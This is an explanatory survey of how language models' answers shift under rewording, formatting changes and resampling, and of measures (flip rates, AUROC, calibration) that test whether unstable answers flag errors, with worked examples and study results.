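# Sensitivity to Prompt Wording and Format as a Signal of Language Model Errors

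## What does it mean for an answer to depend on wording or format?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to change its answer when the wording or layout of a question changes but its meaning does not. A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. The prompt is the text a user sends to it. Prompt sensitivity makes models harder to test, because a model's score depends partly on how the tester happened to phrase the questions. It may also be useful, because a person who cannot check a model's reply can ask again in other words and see whether the reply stays the same.

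Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives a medical example. The prompt describes a 72-year-old man with a long history of smoking, a productive cough, shortness of breath, wheezing and a barrel chest. It asks for the most likely diagnosis from four options: pulmonary fibrosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), pulmonary edema and lobar pneumonia. The model correctly chose COPD, but after Alkaeed rearranged the sentences of the prompt, it chose pulmonary edema. Such a change of answer is a flip. This one is a correctness flip because the answer went from right to wrong, and recognising it as one requires the answer key. A single example doesn't show how often flips happen.

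A tester could ask the same question in other forms without changing its medical content, for example by listing pulmonary edema first, numbering the options from 1 to 4 instead of lettering them, putting each option on its own line, or asking for the reply in a different output format. A rewording changes the question's words but not its correct answer, while a format change alters the layout, separators, answer labels or output instructions. The change can be as small as an added article. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) show GPT-3.5 sorting a question into a different category after such an edit to the description of one category.

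Most tests insert many questions into one template, a fixed prompt pattern with slots. A simple template has the word "Passage", a colon, a slot for the text, a separator, and the word "Answer" with its own slot. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent templates. It varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style but keeps the descriptive words the same, so that a change in meaning can't explain the result.

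The output can change without the answer flipping. When Alkaeed replaced words in the prompt and kept its structure, the model still chose COPD but put the diagnosis in a field called "My answer is" instead of "answer", as the instructions had asked. A program that looks for the field "answer" would find nothing. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that read images and answer yes-or-no questions, between 3.2 and 8.7 percent of responses dropped out because the software could not extract a yes or a no. Free-text replies are also hard to compare, because two with different wording may mean the same thing. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) compared replies to the trivia question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" and five rewordings of it, and put two replies in the same group only if each implied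 the other. They computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all replies fall into one group and grows as the replies spread across more groups. It was 0.72, so the replies did not all agree.

### Repeating the same prompt

A model can also give different answers when the prompt stays exactly the same. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In the notation of *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a token $v$ with logit $z_v$ then has the probability

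$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. If only two tokens compete, with logits of 2 and 1, the leader has a probability of 0.73 at $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the leader takes practically all the probability. Always taking the leading token is greedy decoding, and it removes the element of chance. At higher temperatures the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a user who sends the identical prompt several times is resampling.

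Resampling can change a model's answer even when the wording of the question stays the same. Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, who voiced Gomez in the cartoon version of *The Addams Family*. Under greedy decoding it always gave the correct name, John Astin, but with random decoding it sometimes answered the same question with Ted Cassidy. A tester who rewords questions at a high temperature therefore cannot tell whether the new wording or the random sampling changed the answer, which is why studies of rewording usually use greedy decoding.

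Even greedy decoding is not fully repeatable in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differ because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so different orders give slightly different sums.

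Such differences matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model running alone with the same model running in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at each of those steps the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. As a control, they ran every sequence alone a second time and found no changes. A study of rewording needs a similar control, which means sending the identical prompt twice under the test conditions and counting how many answers change. A changed token doesn't always change the answer, since "Queens" and "New York City" can both correctly describe the same location.

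### Accuracy spread and flips

Sensitivity can refer to changes in a model's total score or to changes in its answers to individual questions. Sclar and colleagues measure the first with the performance spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a set of equivalent formats. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats drawn at random for each, they found a median spread of 7.5 percentage points, and in an extreme case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between formats. These figures describe only the 2023 models they tested. The total score can stay the same even when many individual answers change. In this survey, sensitivity means the share of questions on which the answer flips, unless otherwise noted.

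If a model's accuracy differs between two formats, some of its answers must have changed. A ten-point drop, for example, means that at least ten percent of the questions went from right to wrong. But answers can also change while accuracy stays the same, because gains and losses can cancel. In the invented test below, a model answers ten multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in two rewordings.

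| Question | Correct | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | C | C |
| 6 | D | D | D | B |
| 7 | B | C | B | B |
| 8 | C | A | A | C |
| 9 | D | A | B | B |
| 10 | B | D | D | D |
| **Number right** | | **6** | **6** | **6** |

Accuracy is 60 percent each time, so the spread is zero, yet half of the questions received more than one answer. The same pattern occurs in real data. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a test in which rewording the answer options changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and attributes both changes to the surface form of the options.

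Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, provide a set of measures that keeps the individual questions in view. Let there be $N$ questions, and let $a_{ij}$ be the answer to wording $j$ of question $i$, with $j=0$ for the original and $j=1,\dots,k$ for the rewordings. Let $m_i$ be the majority answer over all these wordings and $c_i$ the correct answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the original answer differs from the majority answer:

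$$\text{Mismatch} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_{i0} \neq m_i]$$

In the table this happens on questions 5, 7 and 9, so the rate is 30 percent. The share of questions with at least two distinct answers is

$$\text{Distinct} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\{a_{i0},\dots,a_{ik}\}| \geq 2\,\big]$$

which is 50 percent here, since questions 6 and 8 also count. Accuracy on at least one wording and accuracy on all wordings are

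$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \mathbb{1}[a_{ij}=c_i], \qquad A_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j \mathbb{1}[a_{ij}=c_i]$$

The two figures in the table are 80 percent, well above the ordinary accuracy, and 40 percent, well below it. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between them the reliability gap. They also found gains and losses cancelling out in practice. In one case, majority-vote accuracy equalled the original accuracy even though the mismatch rate was 23 percent.

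Each added rewording can only raise $A_{\text{any}}$ and the share with distinct answers or leave them unchanged, and can only lower $A_{\text{all}}$ or leave it unchanged, so values from studies with different numbers of rewordings are not comparable. Faghih and colleagues interpret $A_{\text{any}}$ as a sign of knowledge that the model has but does not always retrieve, because a free-text answer is never correct by luck. This reasoning does not apply to multiple choice, where a model that guessed at random among four options, independently on each of three wordings, would be right at least once on 58 percent of questions.

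*PSF-Med* uses a flip rate, which is the share of questions on which at least one rewording changes the original answer. With the same wordings and answer labels, this equals the share of questions with at least two distinct answers, because there is only one answer if every rewording agrees with the original. The rate of disagreement over all pairs of wordings is a different measure, and it is 33 percent in the table (10 of 30 pairs). On 500 medical questions, the models ranked in the same order by pairwise rate and by flip rate.

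### What can be measured without an answer key

Mismatch and the share with distinct answers compare a model's answers only with one another, so they can be computed without an answer key. $A_{\text{any}}$, $A_{\text{all}}$, the accuracy spread and the count of correctness flips all require one.

The sensitivity score of Errica and colleagues belongs with the measures that need no key. They average the model's probability for each of $C$ categories over many rewordings of the instructions, and take the entropy of that average $\bar p$, divided by its largest possible value:

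$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y=1}^{C} \bar p(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar p(y \mid x)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. If there are six categories, and 27 of 30 rewordings always produce one category while the other 3 always produce another, the score is 0.18. Unlike the count of distinct answers, the score distinguishes a single differing answer from an even split.

Comparing a model's answers across wordings is attractive when no one has written down the correct ones. A hospital or a software company may put thousands of such questions to a model, and running each question a few more times costs far less than paying experts to answer them. But the comparison can't expose an error that the model repeats in every wording, as it does for question 10 in the table. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) included an extreme case, a baseline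 that ignored the question and always gave the most common answer. It was perfectly consistent and 23 percent accurate. Averages over whole data sets can mislead in the same way. In tests by Errica and colleagues, Llama 3 was about three times as sensitive on a set of questions (0.127) as on a set of scientific abstracts (0.043), yet it classified the questions better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.848 against 0.627.

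The measures that need no answer key still assume that the rewordings have the same answer. Taparia and colleagues discuss the question "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?", to which Gemma 3 27B kept answering *The Gangster* instead of *The Kentuckian*. "First movie" could mean the first credited role or the earliest appearance on screen. A rewording might settle that ambiguity, and a changed answer would then reflect a different question rather than an unreliable answer.

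Grading can also hide flips. Question 9 went from one wrong answer, A, to another, B, so a tester who records only "right" or "wrong" sees no change. The share of questions with distinct labels then drops from 50 to 40 percent, and the mismatch rate drops from 30 to 20 percent. The hidden flips are all between wrong answers, which a search for errors should catch. Faghih and colleagues compare grades ("correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted") on their two sets of factual questions, so the mismatch rate there requires an answer key, although the formula itself does not. For mathematics, they also report a version that treats each wrong number as a separate answer.

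Software engineers have long checked programs by comparing outputs with one another. Testers often cannot say what the correct output of a complex program would be, which is called the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) explains, avoids this problem by changing the input in a known way and checking whether the output changes as it should. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the method to language processing with a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the result, while its directional tests make changes that should push the result one way. For example, if a tester adds "You are lame." to a message addressed to an airline, a program that rates the message's mood should not rate it as more positive.

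Ribeiro and colleagues ran their invariance tests on unlabelled airline tweets. Replacing one place name with another changed the classifications of three commercial services and two research models in 6.4 to 20.8 percent of cases. Swapping two neighbouring letters did so in 3.8 to 10.4 percent. Those programs could only sort texts into fixed classes. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the approach to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and the studies by Errica, Faghih and their colleagues extend it to reworded instructions and free-text answers. In CheckList, such changes are defects to report and repair, but a user without an answer key can also treat them as a warning that a particular answer may be wrong.

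### Ranking answers by suspicion

Testing how well the warning works requires a test set with known answers. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard interpretation, in which 0.5 means a random ranking and 1.0 means perfect separation.

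The same table can be used to compute an AUROC. Each original answer gets a suspicion score, which is the share of its question's two rewordings that produced a different answer. The four wrong originals are questions 7, 8, 9 and 10, with scores of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0. The six right ones are questions 1 to 4 with a score of 0, question 5 with 1 and question 6 with 0.5. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 14 pairs, the scores are equal in 7, and the right answer has the higher score in 3. If each tie counts as half a point, the AUROC is 17.5/24, or 0.73.

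A score built from a handful of rewordings takes only a few values, so ties are likely. Taparia and colleagues' formula gives no credit for a tie and would yield an AUROC of 14/24, or 0.58, on the same data. The derivation in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) assumes that ties do not occur. Removing question 10, the stable error, would raise the AUROC with half credit for ties to 0.86.

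A score can rank answers well by their risk of error but still estimate that risk poorly. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed error rate, so that about 30 percent of the answers given a 30 percent chance of error are wrong. The expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the distance between the score and the observed error rate, weighting each group by its size. In the table, one of the five answers with a score of 0 is wrong, as are one of the two with a score of 0.5 and two of the three with a score of 1, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.2. On the medical questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the answer probabilities of a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.811 but had a calibration error of 0.331. A reviewer could use such a score to decide which answers to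 check first, but not to estimate how many errors remain.

Missing labels are a problem for training as well as for testing. In self-training, a model answers questions that have no verified answers, and its developers then train it on its own answers, called pseudo-labels. They might keep only the answers that stayed the same under every rewording. From the table, they would keep the answers to questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Four of these are correct and one is a stable error, but the developers would have no way to tell which one is wrong.

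Training can also directly reward firm answers, whether or not they are true. To make a model less sensitive to rounding differences, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a training penalty that widens the gap between its top two tokens, regardless of which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of generated texts that changed when prompts were run in a batch instead of alone fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with larger drops for wider required gaps.

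## Why would an unstable answer be more likely to be wrong?

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, A and B, and gives A the higher logit. The gap between the two logits is the margin, $m = z_A - z_B$, and under greedy decoding the model answers A as long as the margin is above zero. A rewording changes the tokens that the model processes, so it shifts both logits and moves the margin by some amount $\delta$. The answer flips only if

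$$m + \delta < 0$$

which means that the rewording has to push the margin down by more than its original size. If rewordings typically move the margin by about 1 in either direction, a margin of 0.3 will often change sign and a margin of 6 almost never will.

When a fact appears often in the training data, the model tends to give the right answer a logit far above the others, which makes the margin large. When the fact appears rarely, no candidate stands out, and the top one may rank first because of a loose association with some word in the question. Such an answer is often wrong and easy to displace. A flip is therefore a sign of a small margin, which is itself a sign of missing knowledge. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) puts this idea more generally, treating confidence as a hidden quantity and stability under reformulation as one of its visible signs, along with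 predictive uncertainty and agreement across resampled answers.

The premise about knowledge is the one that can fail. A model may have learned something false, such as a misconception that is more common in its training text than the correction, and give the false answer a large margin over the alternatives. Small changes to the prompt will not change that answer, so it looks just like a correctly learned fact.

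### How far a rewording moves the scores

The argument also assumes that rewording a question has only a small effect on the model, which isn't always true. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. For "Is there pleural effusion?" the logit for "yes" was 8.75 above the logit for "no". For "Is pleural fluid present?", which asks the same thing, it was 0.625 below. Counting only these two tokens, the probability of "yes" fell from more than 0.999 to 0.35. The example comes from a collection of cases where the answer flipped, so it shows that such large shifts occur but not how often.

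Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived an approximate upper limit on the shift. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the answer token $y$. For small differences, the change in log probability is roughly the gradient (the rate at which the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state) multiplied by the difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, then gives

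$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The limit is low if the model maps prompts with the same meaning to nearly the same hidden state. Liu and Chu found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of such prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose. An image classifier that they trained for comparison moved images of the same class closer together over most of its depth.

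They also ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and then ran the remaining layers. Without this replacement, the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed by an average of 2.49 between equivalent prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. The distance between hidden states is therefore a cause of the difference in probability, although a later replacement also leaves fewer layers in which the two computations can diverge again.

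The limit applies to one token's log probability, but whether the answer flips depends on the gap between the log probabilities of two candidates. If a rewording makes both candidates more likely by the same factor, the answer stays the same. The approximation also works best for small distances, and the measured distances are not small. Still, within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to have higher measured sensitivity.

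Liu and Chu made one, two or three changes to each prompt, using keyboard typos; stray spaces, capitals and punctuation marks; or synonyms from GPT-5.4. Across most of their 11 models and five data sets, typos changed the hidden state the most and synonyms changed it the least. Liu and Chu attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer may have a single token for "question" but need several for "quesiton", while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. They also compared synonyms with changes in token order, but the paper's main text and appendix give opposite results.

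All of these models have at most four billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with typos. Alkaeed cites a 2024 test called RAmBLA in which GPT-4 still had an F1 score of 0.84 on clinical questions after three character errors. Where typos affect a model more than synonyms do, an answer that changes after a typo is weaker evidence of a small margin than one that changes after a synonym, because a stronger effect can also change an answer with a large margin.

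Liu and Chu also found that the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did in every model except two of the GPT-2 models. The template may raise the logits of all options together, so its larger share doesn't mean that it decides the answer. But a layout can favour one answer position regardless of the question (positional bias), and a flip caused by this bias reveals less about what the model knows.

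### Do small margins go with errors?

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, tested whether confident answers are also stable ones. They gave three models the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA in 12 templates with greedy decoding. Their measure of confidence was the probability of the leading option, whichever it was, averaged over the templates. For sensitivity they used a score called PromptSensiScore, which is the share of template pairs in which the model is right under one template and wrong under the other. If the model is right under $r$ of $n$ templates, the score for that question is

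$$S = \frac{r(n-r)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

so 11 right answers out of 12 give 0.17 and nine give 0.41. In all three models, confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest scores and fell as the scores rose. The definitions don't force this result, because a model could be nearly certain of a different option under each template. The result connects confidence with stability but not with truth. A question that the model gets wrong under all 12 templates has a score of zero, the same as one that it always gets right.

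In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found evidence that more confident answers are also more likely to be correct. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen answer to separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87 percent correctly. AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 across the models. Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated.

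An AUROC of 0.86 leaves room for many confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions that a model consistently answered correctly under both greedy and random decoding. They put each question into a longer prompt, such as one written as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. Between 10 and 40 percent of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. One of their three measures of certainty was the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, a form of margin. The problem was worse after instruction tuning. About a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

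These errors were confident but still depended on the prompt, since the model had answered the plain question correctly. A tester who started from the child's prompt could expose them by asking the question plainly, though changing a word or two might not be enough. The errors also overlapped between prompts more than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors under the child's prompt and under a second prompt about two students taking a test overlapped by 27 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for random selections of errors.

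Other errors persist however the question is worded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-asked factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using about ten paraphrases, several instructions and several decoding settings. At least one attempt produced the right answer in 62 percent of cases, while in 36 percent every attempt was wrong and none expressed doubt. The 36 percent includes cases where the answer changed from one wrong name to another, so it isn't exactly the share of stable errors. The 62 percent makes rewording look more effective than it is. Among the questions that some paraphrase corrected, the median share of paraphrases with the right answer was 17 percent for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama. If each rewording has a 15 percent chance of producing the right answer, three independent rewordings will produce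 at least one right answer only 39 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues then added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The share of errors that stayed wrong without signs of doubt fell from 36 to 4 percent, and most of the others became cases where the model admitted uncertainty at least once. Many of the persistent errors may therefore have been guesses made because the original instructions asked for an answer. So missing knowledge doesn't always make answers change, and a user who gets the same reply to ten wordings can't conclude that the model knows the answer.

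### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose the argument mostly holds, and a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Rewording the questions then changes 10 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones.

| Original answer | Flips | Stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | **180** | **820** | **1,000** |

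Of the 180 answers that flip, 100 (56 percent) are wrong, compared with 100 of the 820 stable answers (12 percent). A reviewer who checks only the 180 unstable answers finds 100 errors, whereas 180 answers picked at random would contain about 36, but the reviewer misses the other half of the errors. As a score with only two values, "flipped" or "not flipped", the test has an AUROC of 0.70 with half credit for ties.

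The 56 percent depends on how accurate the model is. Before the test, the odds that an answer is wrong are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Flips are five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so a flip multiplies the odds by five:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flip})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{flip})} = \frac{0.5}{0.1} \times \frac{200}{800} = \frac{5}{4}$$

If a better model gets 950 questions right and the two flip rates stay the same, 95 right answers and 25 wrong ones flip. Only 21 percent of the unstable answers are then wrong, compared with 3 percent of the stable ones, and a reviewer has to check almost five unstable answers to find one error. If right and wrong answers flipped equally often, an unstable answer would be no more likely to be wrong than a stable one.

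### Accurate models look more consistent

Comparisons between models have a further complication. Suppose a model answers every wording of every question correctly with the same probability $p$, and each wording is independent of the others. The probability that it gets two wordings right is $p \times p$, and for $k$ wordings it is

$$A_{\text{all}} = p^k$$

With six wordings, a model with $p = 0.8$ gets all of them right on 26 percent of questions, compared with 53 percent for $p = 0.9$ and 94 percent for $p = 0.99$. Better models look far more consistent even though every question is equally hard for a given model. Ranking such models by consistency would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy, because the flips carry no further information about the models.

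The same assumptions also produce more flips among wrong answers. With $p = 0.9$, a single rewording changes a right answer 10 percent of the time and a wrong answer at least 90 percent of the time. Wrong answers would flip more often simply because most answers are right, so flips would still help find errors, as a majority vote does, but would not identify questions on which the model lacks knowledge. Faghih and colleagues report separately how often right answers become wrong and wrong answers become right, and a comparison of these rates has to allow for this effect.

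Real answers to different wordings are not independent. In the earlier table of ten questions, the model is right 60 percent of the time on each of three wordings. If its answers were independent, it would get all three right on 22 percent of the questions, but it does so on 40 percent because the right answers cluster on certain questions. A tester with an answer key can make the same comparison on real data. The further $A_{\text{all}}$ is above $p^k$, the more the model's errors are due to particular questions rather than unlucky wordings.

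Zhuo and colleagues' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, show how much this clustering can differ between models. If successes were independent across templates, the expected PromptSensiScore would be $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of problems solved. GPT-4o solved 80 percent, which would imply a score of 0.32, but its actual score was 0.15. Llama 3 70B solved 71 percent, which would imply 0.41, but its actual score was 0.07. Llama 3 70B was therefore more stable despite being less accurate, the opposite of what accuracy alone would produce. It tended to fail under all 12 templates on the problems it found hard, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some of them.

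Stability can also change while knowledge stays about the same. Zhuo and colleagues added solved examples to the prompts of four Qwen1.5 models. On school science questions, the examples hardly improved accuracy but clearly reduced sensitivity, with the largest drop after the first example. Some of the flips without examples therefore probably came from uncertainty about how to respond rather than about the science.

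### Agreement as an estimate of confidence

A count of agreeing rewordings is most useful when the model's probabilities are hidden, as they are in many commercial services. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, give a theory of why the count can stand in for them. Consider two answers and greedy decoding, and let $m$ be the margin of A over B at the average hidden state of all the rewordings. Each rewording adds a random nudge $\eta$, so the share of rewordings that produce A is

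$$p_A = P(m + \eta > 0)$$

Now assume that $\eta$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, with mean 0 and scale 1. The probability that $m + \eta$ is positive is then

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}$$

The right-hand side is the probability the model gives to A at temperature 1. If the margin is 1, about 73 of 100 rewordings produce A. A user could therefore estimate this probability without seeing it, by counting how many rewordings produce A.

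This result requires that there are only two serious candidates, that the nudges favour neither on average, and that the scale of the nudges is exactly 1. If the scale is 2, only 62 percent of the rewordings produce A, which is the probability the model would give A at temperature 2. Yang and colleagues checked the shape of the distribution for one model, one data set and one style of rewording, and found it approximately logistic. Even if every assumption holds, the count recovers the model's confidence in A, which can differ from the chance that A is right. If the model is overconfident, its answers will also agree across rewordings too often.

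Yang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, using three sets of multiple-choice science questions and ten rewordings of each question. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the answers as the confidence. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.95, depending on the model, the question set and the style of rewording. Their baseline assigned full confidence to every answer, so its AUROC was 0.5 by construction and its calibration error equaled its error rate. For Mistral 7B on the harder set, ARC-Challenge, rewording with added detail reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.13 and gave an AUROC of 0.85.

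Accuracy fell at the same time, from 74 to 60 percent. The Brier score, which penalises both wrong predictions and misplaced confidence, hardly changed, going from 0.517 to 0.509 (lower is better). On the easier set, the score got worse for Mistral under every style of rewording. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. One original question was which part of the digestive system "first causes chemical changes to food", and the right option is saliva in the mouth. Llama 2 7B changed this to a question about a digestive organ whose enzymes start a breakdown "leading to nutrient extraction and energy release". That description points towards the stomach or the small intestine, so the rewording favours a wrong answer, contrary to the theory's assumption.

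Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, start from a different idea. They regard sensitivity as a kind of overfitting, in which a model has tied its answers to particular strings of tokens instead of to their meaning. If $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of answers to wording $t_i$, and all $M$ wordings of a question are equally likely, they define the model's answer to the question itself as the average:

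$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} Q(t_i)$$

A random sample of rewordings estimates the model's average answer across wordings, as a poll estimates the views of a population. The theory doesn't require a logistic distribution or only two possible answers, but it has the same gap, because the model's average answer can be wrong. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.85 when six samples came from six different wordings instead of all from one.

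With twelve samples per question, spreading them over six wordings raised the AUROC of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 0.79 to 0.84, while the base version stayed at about 0.88. Wording also accounted for a larger share of the chat version's variation. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training made the model overfit to phrasing. Both versions share their pretraining, so missing knowledge alone can't easily explain the difference between them.

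## Do answers that change under rewording turn out to be wrong more often?

In most published tests, answers that change under rewording are wrong more often. A changed answer is a strong sign of error on mathematics problems and a weaker one on obscure facts. The strength of the sign also depends on how accurate the model is and how carefully the tester prepared the rewordings.

Some studies compare whole models and find that the more accurate ones change their answers less, but this doesn't show which answers are wrong. Better evidence comes from comparing how often a single model's right and wrong answers change. The most direct test scores each answer by how much it changes and uses AUROC to measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones.

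### Comparisons between models

According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to between 15 and 30 percent of benchmark questions when the questions were reworded. This measures how often answers changed, but not whether they were right.

Faghih and colleagues found similar instability in 13 models on four sets of questions: SimpleQA (short, often obscure factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K, and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The original answer differed from the majority answer on up to 23 percent of questions. In the worst case, more than 47 percent of questions received conflicting answers. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points and never by more than 7.3. Larger and more accurate models were generally more stable.

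Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, show that a correlation between instability and error may mean little. They asked nine models whether 50 mathematical theorems were true, using a standard statement of each theorem and about six rewordings. They first measured instability as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of a theorem's wordings that the model gets right. Across the nine models, the average of this measure had a correlation of −0.965 with accuracy. Thomas and Thomas point out that the formula makes such a correlation inevitable, because $p$ is itself the accuracy on that theorem.

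They also counted the theorems that each model got right in every wording. DeepSeek V3 did so on 82 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 50 percent, although their accuracies were only ten points apart (96.4 and 86.0 percent). Under the $p^k$ formula, accuracy alone would have produced a wider gap of about 40 points, because small differences in accuracy compound over several wordings.

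A model that fails one wording of a theorem is more likely to fail another than its overall accuracy would predict. Thomas and Thomas tested this by shuffling each model's right and wrong marks among all its questions 10,000 times and recounting the theorems it got right in every wording. The share of such theorems was about nine percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis.

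### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Faghih and colleagues also compared the two groups of answers within each model, under greedy decoding. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword the questions by changing the structure or tone, for example by reordering clauses or making the question more formal. They discarded any rewording that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. This left an average of 8.4 rewordings per question on GSM8K.

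In the table below, "lost" is the percentage of originally right answers for which the majority answer was not right. "Corrected" is the percentage of all other original answers for which the majority answer was right.

| Model | SimpleQA: lost / corrected | TruthfulQA: lost / corrected | GSM8K: lost / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5 / 1.6 | 13.2 / 15.5 | 6.9 / 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 / 3.6 | 11.2 / 14.0 | 2.0 / 17.2 |
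| GPT-4.1 | 11.3 / 7.2 | 5.8 / 13.5 | 1.9 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.4 / 0.5 | 21.1 / 8.5 | 10.9 / 23.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32.6 / 0.7 | 10.7 / 11.9 | 3.2 / 19.6 |

On GSM8K, the majority was far more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4.1 originally solved about 912 of 970 problems. The majority overturned about 17 of those right answers and 13 of the 58 wrong ones, so 43 percent of the overturned answers were wrong, compared with 6 percent of all answers. For Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, the figures were 43 and 37 percent, so an overturned answer was only slightly more likely to be wrong than the average answer.

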